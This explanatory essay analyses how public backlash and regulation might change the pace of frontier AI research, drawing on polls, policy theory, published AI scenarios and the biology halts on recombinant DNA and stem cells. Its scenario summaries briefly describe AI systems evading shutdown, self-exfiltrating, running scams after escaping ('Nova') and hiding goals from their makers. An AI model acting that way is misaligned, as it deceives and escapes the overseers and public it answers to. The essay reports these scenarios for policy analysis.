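# How public backlash and regulation could change the speed of AI progress

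## How public anger can reach the research laboratory

Backlash against a technology is organised public opposition in the form of votes, protests, boycotts, lawsuits or demands for rules. Factory machinery, nuclear power and genetically modified crops all provoked it, and artificial intelligence (AI) now does too. In a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, October 2026). Whether such opinion can change the speed of development depends on which part of the technology it affects.

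Frontier research extends the limits of what a technology can do. In AI, it means developing and training the most capable models. Deployment is the release, sale, building or everyday use of what research has already made possible. Capability pace is how fast the best AI systems improve. Researchers measure it in points a year on an index of test results, or by how long it takes for systems to double the length of task they can complete.

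A rule can restrict deployment with almost no effect on frontier research. In the polling firm Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 68% of 1,012 likely American voters supported a law that would let only people above the age of 16 use AI, and 18% opposed it. Such a law would require developers to check users' ages, but it would not restrict training. A developer could start on its next model with the same chips and staff, and the law would affect its research only through the business it lost among teenagers. By contrast, a cap on the compute (the computing capacity that trains and runs AI models) used in any one training run would slow frontier research at once, while users of existing models would notice nothing for months.

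### From a harm to the pace of research

Suppose an AI system wipes a hospital group's patient records. For public anger to affect AI research, someone first has to establish that the AI was responsible and not a careless contractor. The story then has to hold the attention of people who were never patients there. That attention becomes a political demand once voters, unions or patients' groups ask for a particular remedy from someone who can grant it. A legislature, regulator or court may turn the demand into a rule, often a narrower one than the protesters wanted. The rule may or may not change the speed of frontier research. If it does, the new speed leads to more or fewer harms, which can start the process again.

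A harm leads to a change in research speed only if each of four steps happens. If each step had a 50% chance (an invented figure), only one harm in sixteen would change research speed. With ten such harms, the chance that at least one would do so is a little under one half. This calculation treats the harms as independent, but two accidents in the same month probably have more effect than two accidents five years apart.

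Commentators who expect a backlash often trace its effects only as far as new regulation. *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025), a commentary from the research institute Brookings, argues that people demand action as abuses come to light and that policymakers typically respond with new rules, as they did with cars, television and the internet. The only slowdown it describes is in adoption by people who distrust the technology, which affects deployment rather than research. Because it draws on examples of technologies that governments did regulate, it doesn't show how often public alarm led to no regulation.

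In the last link, from research speed back to harms, slower research can either reduce harms or increase them. It may delay dangerous capabilities and so prevent accidents, in which case public anger fades, and support for the rule fades with it. But a rule can also drive the work to a country or company with weaker safeguards, or hold back a safer model while an older, faulty one stays in use. Some harms hardly depend on frontier research at all. Job displacement (the loss of work to a machine or AI system) can go on for years as employers adopt existing models, so a halt to training would not quickly calm people who had lost their jobs. The reverse case may matter more for forecasts. If a rule on deployment removes the visible harms, it also removes the reason for anger, and frontier research then continues at full speed with little public attention.

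### Five routes to research

Public pressure can affect the laboratory through politics by halting research, cutting off public funding, requiring approval before sale, limiting inputs such as sites and power, or raising costs and risks for investors.

A moratorium is the fastest way for public anger to affect a laboratory. It is a temporary halt, by law or by agreement, to a defined activity, and its effect depends heavily on how that activity is defined. A ban on training runs above a certain amount of compute would stop the largest projects on its first day, while work on better algorithms and smaller models continued. Developers can also agree on a halt among themselves without waiting for a law, but the agreement lasts only as long as each of them trusts the others to keep it.

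Governments can also stop funding research. Losing public funding may end a project for a university biologist whose salary and equipment come from grants, while a privately financed laboratory continues the same experiments. Private companies pay for most frontier AI training, so withdrawing public money would do little to slow AI, at least until a government becomes a large funder or customer.

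Requiring approval before sale lets research continue but regulates which products reach the market. The developer pays for tests, waits for the regulator's decision and risks a refusal. A drug without approval is worth very little to its maker, but an AI developer could still use an unapproved model internally, for instance to write code for the next one. An approval rule would therefore probably restrain frontier research less in AI than in medicine, unless it also covered internal use.

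Limits on inputs such as data centres can affect research even when they aren't aimed at it. A county council that refuses a permit for a data centre may be concerned only about water, noise and electricity bills, as many American opponents of AI data centres are. But the same building can train new models or run existing ones for customers, and when compute runs short, the developer decides which to cut. A company that fears its rivals would be inclined to protect training and let customers wait, while one that needs cash might do the opposite.

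Finally, investors can pull back before any rule exists. Lawsuits, boycotts and the prospect of regulation make future profits less certain, so lenders and shareholders ask for a higher return. The prospect of regulation can also speed up research for a short time, if a developer hurries to finish a training run before a ban takes effect.

Several of these routes are indirect: the rule lowers expected sales, which leaves less money for research. Suppose a developer expects $10 billion from the sale of a new model and must spend $7 billion to create it (these figures are also invented). An age limit that removes a tenth of the customers cuts the $10 billion to $9 billion, and the project is still profitable. If an approval procedure then delays the sales by a year, and investors want a 15% annual return, the $9 billion is worth about $7.8 billion today. A one-in-five chance that the regulator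 refuses the model lowers the expected value to about $6.3 billion, which is less than the cost. The developer would now cancel the training run or shrink it, even though neither law mentions training.

This mechanism works slowly, because the developer has already spent the money for the model now in training and the cut affects later ones. It is weaker where investors focus on profits many years away and care little about this year's customers, or where a government provides funding for military reasons. A small loss of sales may not affect research at all. In the example, the age limit alone changes only the profit.

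### Why majority disapproval often changes nothing

Salience is the weight people give an issue when they vote or act, whichever side they take. AI has low salience in the United States, even though many people there view it negatively. In Echelon Insights' June 2026 poll, 43% of likely voters expected AI to be more harmful than helpful for humanity, while 36% expected the reverse, and 62% opposed an AI data centre in their own community. But only 1% named AI as the biggest issue facing the country, and 4% ranked it first or second, compared with 46% for the cost of living.

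People can sincerely fear AI and still choose a candidate based on the price of groceries. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) covers a Chapman University survey in which AI "harming the political process" ranked third among all fears, behind corrupt officials and another world war. Harm from AI to the economy ranked seventh. PBS News reported in *AP Voter Poll* (2026) that on election day in November 2026, about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's top issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy.

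Politicians' offices read the public in much the same way. In a survey of senior congressional staff in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 93% put inflation and the cost of living among the three issues that would matter most to voters in the midterm elections. Only 6% put AI and data centres there, with hardly any difference between the parties. A member of Congress who believes those figures expects to lose few votes by ignoring the majority on AI. There is no obvious reward for taking up the cause either, since few respondents in the AP-NORC survey thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, as the Los Angeles Times reported.

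However, Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported that the firm Blue Rose Research had found AI rising quickly as an election issue, ahead of guns, climate change and abortion. This partly fits the Echelon poll, in which AI also ranked ahead of guns and abortion, at 2% each, though behind the environment and climate change, at 6%. All of these issues ranked far below the cost of living. Local issues are probably an exception. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters in November 2026, though not the most important one.

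A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that can quickly move an issue up the political agenda. The political scientist Thomas Birkland defines the term more strictly. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019), he restates that a potential focusing event is rare and harmful, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and to those in power at the same moment. He calls it "potential" because nobody can tell how much attention an event will draw until afterwards; he looked for effects over the following two years. The definition fits an accident far better than job losses that arrive a few at a time across thousands of firms. For the same reason, an aeroplane crash gets more political attention than the many car accidents that together kill more people.

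Even a large event may not change policy. John Kingdon, whose 1984 work underlies most research on the subject, described three largely independent streams: the problems people recognise, the policy proposals specialists have worked out, and the political mood and balance of power. A policy window opens when the politics allow someone to join a problem to an available proposal. A disaster can open a window, and so can a worsening of a familiar statistic such as the unemployment rate. Job displacement is more likely to open one through a statistic. Because windows close quickly, advocates of change hurry, while their opponents try to slow the debate until people start asking what the remedy will cost.

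After a crisis, legislatures often pass proposals that predate it. Congress quickly passed the USA Patriot Act after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Birkland notes that conservatives had wanted many of its provisions for years. The commission that investigated the attacks reported in 2004, long after Congress had passed the main legislation. The response also depends on what a legislature has the power to do. Americans blamed school shootings from the 1990s onward on guns, video games, lax parenting and much else, and Congress responded with harsher penalties and money for school security because it could legislate on those. A serious AI accident might similarly lead to an age limit or a restriction on data centres if those bills are already drafted, even if the accident happened inside a research laboratory. The severity of a harm is therefore a poor guide to whether the resulting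 rule will affect frontier research.

Public attention also fades without any help from opponents. The economist Anthony Downs argued in *Up and down with ecology* (Downs, 1972) that the American public seldom attends to one domestic issue for long, even when the problem remains unsolved. He described a cycle of five stages. In the first, only experts and interest groups worry. In the second, a dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that society can soon fix the problem. In the third, they learn what a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. In the fourth, they grow discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over. In the fifth, the issue returns now and then, and the agencies and programmes founded at the height of concern usually survive, so a few months of anger can create a regulator that lasts for decades.

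AI fits Downs's description only in part, so public anger about it may not fade as it does in the cycle he described in 1972. He expected that cycle for problems that harm a minority (usually under 15% of the population), have causes that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not exciting to watch. Job displacement meets the first condition while it is confined to a few occupations, but would stop meeting it if it spread. The second condition holds, because many people use AI and investors have a lot at stake. The third is doubtful, since new models and new incidents keep AI in the news. Downs also thought that conditions are usually at their worst before the public notices them, but AI is still improving, so its harms may grow after the first wave of attention has passed.

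### What to ask of each backlash

A comparison between nuclear power, medicines, crops and AI needs the same facts about each. Five questions bring them out.

- How large was the backlash? The share of people who disapprove is a weak measure on its own. Salience counts for more, and so does the number of people who voted, marched, sued or stopped buying.
- How long was the policy lag, the time from the focusing event to a rule in force? A bill or a speech does not end the lag. AI developers can release several generations of models within the two years over which Birkland looked for effects, so a slow rule may apply to systems that its drafters never saw.
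- What did the rule touch? The answer names the route and the exact activity: an experiment, a grant, a sale, a building site or a source of capital.
- How much did deployment slow, and how much did frontier research slow? A steep fall in sales or construction is compatible with no change at all in the laboratory.
- How long did the effect last, and was there relocation, meaning a move of the restricted work to another country, funder, firm or method?

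The effect on frontier research is the hardest of these to establish, because it requires estimating what would have happened without the backlash or the rule. If an industry was already shrinking because of costs when an accident set off protests, a before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute the decline to the protests. Relocation can also make the effect look larger than it is. When research stops in one country and resumes in another, national figures show a large slowdown, but the world's best results may improve almost as fast as before.

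## What published AI scenarios assume about backlash

A scenario is a detailed story about one way the future could go, which governments and companies use to test their plans. Anyone who writes one about AI has to decide how fast the technology improves and whether public anger can change that speed. Recent scenarios include mass protests, populist election campaigns, and millions of people who refuse to use AI. In most of them, this backlash either slows only the use of AI or changes nothing. That outcome often comes from how the writers built the story rather than from evidence about politics.

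### Where the pace comes from

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five stories about the world in 2030, written for British civil servants. The stories are based on six "critical uncertainties", factors that matter a great deal and are hard to foresee, and each story has a score from 1 to 5 on each factor. The six are capability; distribution and model access (who builds the best systems and who can use them); security; adoption; labour displacement; and global cooperation. Even a 1 for capability means systems substantially better than those of 2026.

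The method dates from an earlier set of scenarios that the same office began in 2023. Its team listed the 32 possible combinations of five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, and threw out those that made no sense. Experts then voted on the remaining 13 and kept the five they found most varied and informative. For the new edition, the team made labour displacement a separate category and rewrote the evidence and the stories. Capability is therefore an input to the scenarios, since the writers set how fast AI improves and then fill in the politics around it.

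This scheme includes public sentiment as a component of adoption. None of the components of capability, which include compute, data, algorithmic efficiency and the automation of AI research, is political. Politics could still affect some of these inputs. The Government Office for Science notes that concern about the sustainability of data centres could influence future development, and that copyright lawsuits could restrict training data. But according to an annex, all five stories assume that neither regulation nor public backlash has prevented the events they describe.

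A separate rule excludes any new UK government policy from the scenarios. This lets a department test how well its own proposal would work in each of the five scenarios, which it couldn't do if they already contained a similar British law. The Government Office for Science acknowledges in its list of limitations that public trust could turn out to be one of the most important influences on adoption, particularly if it led to significant government intervention, which is out of scope.

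*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also starts with the pace of progress. Its two main variables are whether automated research makes capability grow rapidly or progress flattens out, and whether one dominant actor or several competitors develop the best systems. These produce five stories with two endings each. But each story also has its own assumptions, and one story's assumptions include a crisis and public pressure on governments. Backlash can therefore be included as an assumption in a story, just as a chip shortage can.

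Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* without such a grid. They started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next, scrapping the result and starting again many times. This method did not rule out backlash, so where the public has little influence in the scenario, that reflects their judgement about what is likely, which readers can dispute on the merits. They concede that much of the scenario is guesswork.

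### Opposition that slows only use

Of the UK Government Office for Science's five scenarios, "Slow Burn" is the one in which public opposition has the largest effect. Populist parties campaign against AI, some organisations decide not to adopt it, and hospitals, schools and courts avoid certain uses. Capability growth also slows, but the Office attributes this to technical limits. After 2028, developers run short of compute and specialised data, and they reach the limits of current model designs. Public mood varies across the other four scenarios, but opposition does not change capability in any of them.

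| Story | Capability score | What determines the pace | Public mood | What social resistance changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | Too little compute and data, limits of current designs | Considerable opposition, populist campaigns | Adoption by some organisations and in sensitive fields |
| Open Frontier | 1 | Geopolitical conflict that disrupts the supply of compute | Mixed | Some uses in health, education and criminal justice |
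| Augmented Growth | 3 | Larger models and better algorithms | Fairly high trust | How much work people hand over to AI |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | Larger models and better algorithms | Large protests, AI the decisive political issue | No stated effect |
| Take-Off | 5 | AI systems that automate AI research | Strong hostility in parts of the population, mass protests | No stated effect |

The two scenarios in the middle of the table, "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", show the design most clearly. AI systems have almost exactly the same abilities in both, described in mostly the same words. But in "Augmented Growth" people broadly trust AI because it has improved public services, while in "Transformation Economy" unemployment has reached the level of a recession and AI dominates politics.

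In the Government Office for Science's scenario "Slow Burn", a fall in AI share prices in 2028 pushes developers towards selling existing models and away from pure software advances. Public opposition could help to weaken sales, and weak sales could help to cause such a fall, so opposition could affect research slowly and indirectly, through investors' expectations. "Slow Burn" includes opposition, weak sales and the fall in share prices, but doesn't connect them.

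"Open Frontier" is harder to believe. Rogue AI systems gather resources and evade shutdown, and criminals and states launch frequent cyberattacks, yet public opinion is still only "mixed". Perhaps people would get used to this, but the scenario lacks a needed explanation of why accidents on this scale lead to no demand for a remedy.

### Protests that don't reach the laboratory

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, public anger follows the release of a cheap AI model in late 2026 by a fictional American company called OpenBrain. The model can do much of the work of junior programmers. The stock market rises 30% that year, but many people fear for their jobs, and 10,000 protest in Washington.

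Over the next few months the company trains a stronger model, Agent-2, which triples the pace of the company's algorithmic progress, and decides not to release it. About 200 of its staff, 50 government officials and a number of Chinese spies know what the model can do. By March 2027, Agent-2 has helped to build a successor that writes code better than any human. At most six months pass between the protest and automated programming, so even a fast legislature would probably be drafting rules for a model two generations old.

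In the story, OpenBrain keeps the president's administration informed because it is "basically the only actor that can stop them now". Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a note that Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too far out of the loop. After officials see Agent-2, a staff member drafts a memo with options ranging from business as usual to nationalisation. The president listens to advisers from the technology industry and puts off any major step. So up to May 2027, insiders decide the pace, and nobody mentions the protest in their discussions.

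The argument from secrecy is partly convincing, since a model that the public doesn't know about can't cause a focusing event, but it is weaker as a general claim. The fear of unemployment in this story comes from models that people already use, so it would keep growing while the laboratory worked in secret. The argument also assumes that the work stays secret, but in 2026 developers disclosed real accidents with AI agents and paused some training.

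Secrecy plays the same role in "Arms race", one of the stories from the Centre for Future Generations. The American government and three companies run a covert project known to 200 trusted people. When it becomes an open secret, protesters in several countries demand transparency and achieve little. The resemblance to the OpenBrain story shouldn't count as confirmation, because scenario writers are a small circle and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on the OpenBrain story, gave the Centre input or feedback on its scenarios. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hamish Hobbs contributed to both the Centre's scenarios and the British government's.

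In the Centre's "Take-off", public anger leads to firm rules on biosecurity rather than AI research. Terrorists use an openly published AI model to design a virus and release it at an airport. Several travellers die before a lockdown stops the outbreak. Governments then crack down on biology laboratories, monitor wastewater and require ultraviolet disinfection in public buildings. AI developers carry on, and more of them release superintelligent models soon afterwards. Governments often use the remedies they already have, but it still seems unlikely that they would do nothing about the model.

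Governments do act in one ending of "Plateau". A research collective breaks the safeguards of a powerful open model (one that anyone can download and modify). Uncensored versions soon circulate online, and hackers use them in a wave of cyberattacks that turns the public against the whole industry. The United States, the European Union and China ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications), about five times Kokotajlo and colleagues' figure for GPT-4. The ban can't recall copies already in circulation. It also covers only publication, so companies that keep their best models closed go on to build stronger ones, which they sell as protection against the attacks.

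### An incident that leads to limits on development

"Diplomacy" is the only one of the Centre's five stories that depends on an incident and on public pressure throughout. It begins in 2026, when researchers report that a commercial model nearly copied itself to an outside server. The finding alarms experts but is too technical to hold policymakers' attention.

In one published scenario, FrontierAI launches Nova, a personal assistant that millions of people use, in September 2027. Weeks later the company discloses that Nova has escaped. A user had pressed Nova to make quick profits from cryptocurrency, and it copied itself to rented servers and ran scams that brought in about $140,000. The damage is small by the standards of cybercrime, but people know Nova from their own phones and computers, and they can imagine what a stronger version might do.

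The American president responds to the anger by calling on companies to pause further deployments. Early in 2028, governments meet in Washington and agree to pay for more safety research. After a pause of a few months, work on capabilities resumes with better security and continues to accelerate.

Its slower effect is a social movement in which millions of people avoid AI on principle, support businesses that promise human-only service, and begin to influence European policy. The boldest demand comes from a safety-minded AI developer called EthosAI, which in February 2029 asks the American and Chinese governments to ban all models above a certain capability, including those that companies use only internally. Both governments refuse to stop internal development because neither trusts the other to do the same. Instead, by a little over a year after the escape, they have agreed to stop the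 public release of more capable models and have banned open models trained with more than 10²⁷ operations.

The Centre for Future Generations describes two ways this compromise could end. In "Unstable pause", capability keeps accelerating inside the companies. Safety research falls behind because no one is allowed to release the newest systems, so outside researchers can't study them. In 2031, both governments start using the withheld models for their own scientific projects. In this scenario, the backlash makes frontier research less visible and probably more dangerous, but doesn't slow it down.

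In "Licensed utopia", researchers learn to detect deception in AI systems, which makes an agreement easier. By late 2031, dozens of countries have signed a treaty that allows private companies to develop models only up to a capability threshold. Members review the threshold every year and can raise it by a supermajority. Licensed companies accept audits and pay a 25% tax. The treaty does limit frontier research, but it comes about four years after Nova's escape, by which time public hostility has begun to fade. Its effect on the pace of progress is also uncertain, because the few licensed companies quickly build extremely advanced systems.

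In the British scenario "Augmented Growth", public incidents have nearly the opposite effect. Dangerous accidents lead to better safety techniques, and accidents and misuse together push allied countries towards common standards. The systems become more reliable, so people trust them and businesses adopt them widely. Capability ends up no lower than in the scenario without such standards. This outcome is plausible, but discussions of backlash tend to overlook it. A rule that calms the public can enlarge the market, which brings in more money for research.

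The harshest limits in the Centre's stories have little to do with the public. In one ending of "Arms race", China surrounds Taiwan and threatens nuclear war, and the two powers then pause some of their military AI programmes. Governments later restrict commercial AI too, because nobody can tell ordinary use from secret training. In one ending of "Big AI", an American executive order stops cloud companies from hosting the training of large open models, after fake videos of the president embarrassed the White House and the leading developers lobbied for restrictions on their open competitors. In both cases a powerful group wanted the limit for its own reasons. This pattern may be more realistic than it looks, which is a reason to ask who besides the public stood to gain from a rule that followed a real backlash.

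### Job loss as a financial shock

Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, and Alap Shah published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" in February 2026, written as a memo from June 2028. In the preface, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, they call it "a scenario, not a prediction" and ask whether AI optimists could be right and the economy still suffer. According to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026), the premise is that very capable AI agents have replaced large numbers of white-collar workers and so wiped out consumer spending.

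Here, job displacement is the trigger, and consumers react first, without needing an organisation or a law. People without salaries buy less, so companies earn less. The effect on AI research is unclear, because companies with falling sales might cut their spending on AI, or they might buy more of it to save on wages, which would increase the AI industry's revenue. "Transformation Economy" contains much the same mechanism, with lower consumer demand cancelling nearly all of the growth that AI should have brought to Britain while AI improves as fast as ever.

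The essay may also have affected the stock market. Bloomberg reported that the market's fall that week may have been the first caused partly by a self-published work of fiction. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the trading firm published a rebuttal arguing that the essay ignored basic macroeconomics. Investors seem able to take fright at a described harm before any real harm occurs or any rule is passed. This is thin evidence for an effect on research, because it concerns one week of trading and Bloomberg hedged the claim. Training runs would shrink only if share prices stayed low and made it more expensive for AI developers to raise money.

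### Forecasts that assume full speed

Some forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability assume that progress is as fast as technically feasible, which is similar to the British condition that backlash has prevented nothing. Such a forecast estimates how much compute, data and research the task needs, and how soon a determined developer could supply them. It leaves out laws, moratoriums, refused building permits, nervous investors and any developer's own decision to wait, so it is closer to an earliest plausible schedule than to a prediction.

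This is a sensible way to divide the work, because an expert on training runs may know nothing about Congress, and the condition keeps bad political guesses out of a good technical estimate. It becomes a problem when other people repeat the date without the condition.

To turn the conditional forecast into an ordinary one, a forecaster has to account for the chance of a slowdown and its length. Fast progress is likely to cause more visible harm and so more backlash, so applying an average delay isn't enough. Suppose an ability is equally likely to be technically within reach by 2028 or not until 2034. The full-speed forecast then gives a 50% chance by 2028. Suppose also that a backlash would delay the work by three years, and that its chance is 50% if progress is fast but only 10% if progress is slow. (All of these numbers are invented.) The chance that the ability arrives by 2028 is then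 25%, because that requires both fast progress and no backlash.

A forecaster who overlooked the connection would take the 30% average chance of backlash, reduce the 50% by that proportion and get 35%. So the condition matters most for the early dates, which are also the ones that alarm people. If the backlash delayed only sales, though, the 50% would hardly change.

### Reasons to leave backlash out, and the cost

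The need for a clean test justifies leaving out the policies of whoever uses the scenario, but not everyone else's. The most capable systems in the British scenarios come mainly from American companies, with Chinese ones behind them. A British department has no control over American law, so an American backlash is an outside event for it, like a war or a market crash. The Government Office for Science already includes a good deal of foreign policy in its scenarios, from export controls to the nationalisation of China's AI industry. It could also have included an American limit on training, or local refusals of data centres like those that figured in the 2026 midterm elections, without compromising tests of British policy.

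The public's reaction to an accident is hard to foresee, and most accidents lead to no rule at all. That is a weak defence for leaving a backlash out of a scenario, because scenario writers don't usually omit events just because they are hard to predict. The same British stories include a market correction in 2028, a conflict in East Asia and an AI system that hides its goals from its makers. These are also hard to predict, and the writers included them because they would matter.

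A better reason for leaving out backlash is that a scenario should test its users' plans hard, and officials learn little about coping with a danger if a rule removes it in time. This justifies leaving backlash out of some scenarios but not out of a whole set, because a sudden halt to AI development would also test those plans. For example, a health service that had reorganised around next year's models would be in difficulty if they never came.

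When every scenario in a set leaves out the effect of public backlash on AI progress, the speed of AI can seem like something people can prepare for but can't influence. The original British scenarios, for example, treated AI capability as uncertain. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted them for its own planning, it took high capability as a given and used only the three scenarios in which AI keeps advancing. That may be reasonable for a department with no power over AI developers.

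The Centre for Future Generations warns that many people underestimate how strongly society may resist the changes AI brings. Its "Diplomacy" scenario shows that a writer can include such resistance and keep the story coherent by naming the incident, the people who act, the activity they restrict and how many years it takes. Users of the British scenarios could add resistance themselves, since the Government Office for Science suggests testing each story against shocks, including the end of a trend that everyone expects to continue. For example, a department could rerun "Transformation Economy" with an American cap on training in 2029. It would then have to decide how long the cap would last and how much research the cap would stop.

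## Halts and funding limits on biological research: recombinant DNA, stem cells and dangerous viruses

A cap on AI training would restrict research itself, which public opposition to a technology rarely does. Biology has some of the best-documented cases of such restrictions. In 1974 molecular biologists halted certain experiments with recombinant DNA. In 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells. Since 2012, virologists and the US government have several times stopped work that could make viruses more dangerous. These measures applied to experiments or grants rather than products, so they could affect frontier research without reducing sales. They differed widely in how long they lasted and how easily scientists could get around them.

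### A halt that scientists asked for

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different sources, often different species. In the early 1970s, scientists learned to insert it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. Nobody knew whether a bacterium with genes from a tumour virus could escape from the laboratory and make people ill. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, most of the experimenters were biochemists, who had less experience with biological risks than microbiologists.

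The concern started among researchers. *A Controversy On Tape* recounts that participants at the 1973 Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids decided to make their worries public. In July 1974 the Stanford biologist Paul Berg and a group of colleagues published a letter in *Science* and *Nature* that asked scientists everywhere to postpone only two kinds of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one would have given bacteria new combinations of genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would have joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself.

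Some biologists thought even this was too much. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* covers an earlier meeting on the hazards, where Francis Black of Yale warned that safety precautions would reduce the number of grants and make controlling cancer take longer. He argued that scientists who believed in that goal should accept some risk.

The halt lasted about seven months. From 24 to 27 February 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of it with graded precautions. Their principles required every experiment's design to include containment that matched the estimated risk as closely as possible. Individual scientists organised the meeting, whereas states had negotiated the biological weapons treaty that took effect a month later (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025),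 in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, describe the European Molecular Biology Organization as a key actor in the guidelines that followed on both sides of the Atlantic. Similar rules in Europe probably gave American researchers less reason to move their experiments there.

The halt came from scientists who would have to stop some of their own work, not from a public backlash. There had been no accident and no campaign by voters, so the scientists controlled the terms. They defined the forbidden experiments narrowly, kept the halt short and decided when the conditions for ending it had been met.

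According to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, many members of the public thought recombinant DNA seemed to put into practice the plans to remake human beings that writers had discussed in the 1960s. In 1975 the *New York Times* mentioned the possibility of "armies of obedient slaves". The scientists who worked with bacteria and viruses had no such aim, and better containment would not have reassured anyone who feared it.

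### What the public reaction added

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, turned the Asilomar principles into guidelines. They prohibited a few kinds of experiment and set containment levels for the others, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed facilities. The guidelines are a condition of NIH awards and apply to the institutions NIH supports (NIH, 2026), so a company that took no NIH money could legally ignore them.

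Public opposition affected laboratory research that same summer in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard was planning a facility for high-containment experiments. In July 1976 the city council called for a halt to such experiments in the city. A panel of residents, most without scientific training, heard evidence for months and then recommended that the work go ahead with some extra safeguards. The council agreed in February 1977. This halt also lasted about seven months, but it covered only one city and did not apply to low-risk experiments.

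Members of Congress introduced bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have made the rules legally binding and extended them to private companies. None passed. Scientists lobbied against them, and the case for a law weakened as the number of experiments grew and no one fell ill. NIH began to relax its guidelines substantially in 1979.

By then the technique had produced human proteins. In 1977 researchers in California used bacteria to make a small human hormone, and in 1978 the young company Genentech and the City of Hope medical centre made human insulin the same way. That was four years after Berg's letter and two years after the NIH guidelines. The voluntary halt is unlikely to have delayed any experiment by much more than the seven months it lasted. The containment rules probably delayed some groups for longer, because they had to build suitable rooms and obtain weakened bacteria before they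 could start. Even so, a delay of a year or two at most is hard to detect in a field that went from its first experiments to human insulin in about six years.

The guidelines stayed in force long after the public alarm faded, as Downs expected of institutions founded at the height of public concern. NIH did not propose replacing them until August 2026. The draft in its *Request for Comment* (2026) would create a single policy for all biohazards and remove some of the paperwork for low-risk research.

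### The stem cell limit of August 2001

Human embryonic stem cells come from embryos a few days old and can develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin and his colleagues first isolated them in 1998. Other scientists immediately saw their value for studying development and for possible treatments. Opponents objected that researchers had to destroy an embryo to obtain them. This was a moral objection to the research itself, so evidence that the work was safe could not resolve it.

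Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, trace limits on federal money for embryo research back to 1973, before the discovery of human embryonic stem cells. In 1995 Congress prohibited federal funding for any research that created or destroyed human embryos, so Thomson used money from the biotechnology company Geron. In August 2000, NIH under President Clinton published guidelines that would have let it fund work on existing cell lines (populations of cells that a laboratory can keep growing and share with others). The Bush administration then put applications for this funding on hold.

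Bush announced his decision in August 2001, about three years after the discovery. Scientists could use federal money for research on cell lines that already existed, but not to create new lines or to study any created later. The policy did not limit private, state or local funding. The decision disappointed both supporters and opponents of the research and surprised many scientists.

Under the policy, NIH paid for research on human embryonic stem cells for the first time. In 2005 about $24 million of the roughly $550 million in federal spending on stem cells went to this work. But mouse cells had contaminated most of the approved lines, which made them a poor basis for treatments. A scientist who also wanted to study newer lines had to find other money and set up a separate laboratory that used no federally funded equipment. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute complained about the time this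 took. "I'm limiting my effort in this field," he told The Scientist for its article *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*.

### Estimating what would have happened without it

To measure the effect of the 2001 policy, Furman and colleagues had to estimate how American stem cell research would have developed without it. Comparing the number of American papers before and after 2001 would have mixed the policy's effect with two other trends. Papers on a new discovery usually increase for a few years whatever a government does, and the American share of science was falling as other countries spent more on research.

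The economists took the field's 16 founding papers from an NIH report of June 2001. Anyone who built on this work would almost certainly cite at least one of them, so later citations give a rough measure of follow-on research. For each year, the economists counted citations by authors in the United States and by authors elsewhere.

For comparison, they did the same for RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. It was another biological breakthrough of 1998, with American pioneers and a similar early spread to other countries, but no special policy applied to it. Laboratories also could not easily switch between the two subjects, which matters because the comparison would be of little use if the researchers who left stem cell work had all moved to RNA interference. They then used a method called difference-in-differences to test whether the American share of stem cell work fell further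 than the American share of RNA interference work.

An example with invented numbers shows how the calculation works. Suppose that before the policy, American and foreign scientists each cite the core papers in each field 100 times a year. Some years later, the RNA interference papers receive 300 American citations a year and 400 foreign ones, so the American figure is three quarters of the foreign one. The stem cell papers receive 240 foreign citations, so they would receive 180 American ones if American stem cell research had followed the same trend. They actually receive 120, a shortfall of one third, even though American citations in the field have grown by 20%.

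The actual model also adjusts for the year, the age of each paper and how often other scientists tend to cite it. Furman and colleagues summarise the result as a shortfall of 35–40%, mostly in the first few years. Their main comparison gives these figures:

| Years | American follow-on research compared with the counterfactual |
|---|---|
| 2001 | About 51% lower |
| 2002–2003 | About 59% lower |
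| 2004–2007 | About 29% lower |
| 2007 alone | No statistically significant gap |

American output hit its lowest point in 2003, at about 40% of the expected level. That is a large effect for a policy that banned no experiments. But the gap closed after about six years, before President Obama lifted the restriction in March 2009.

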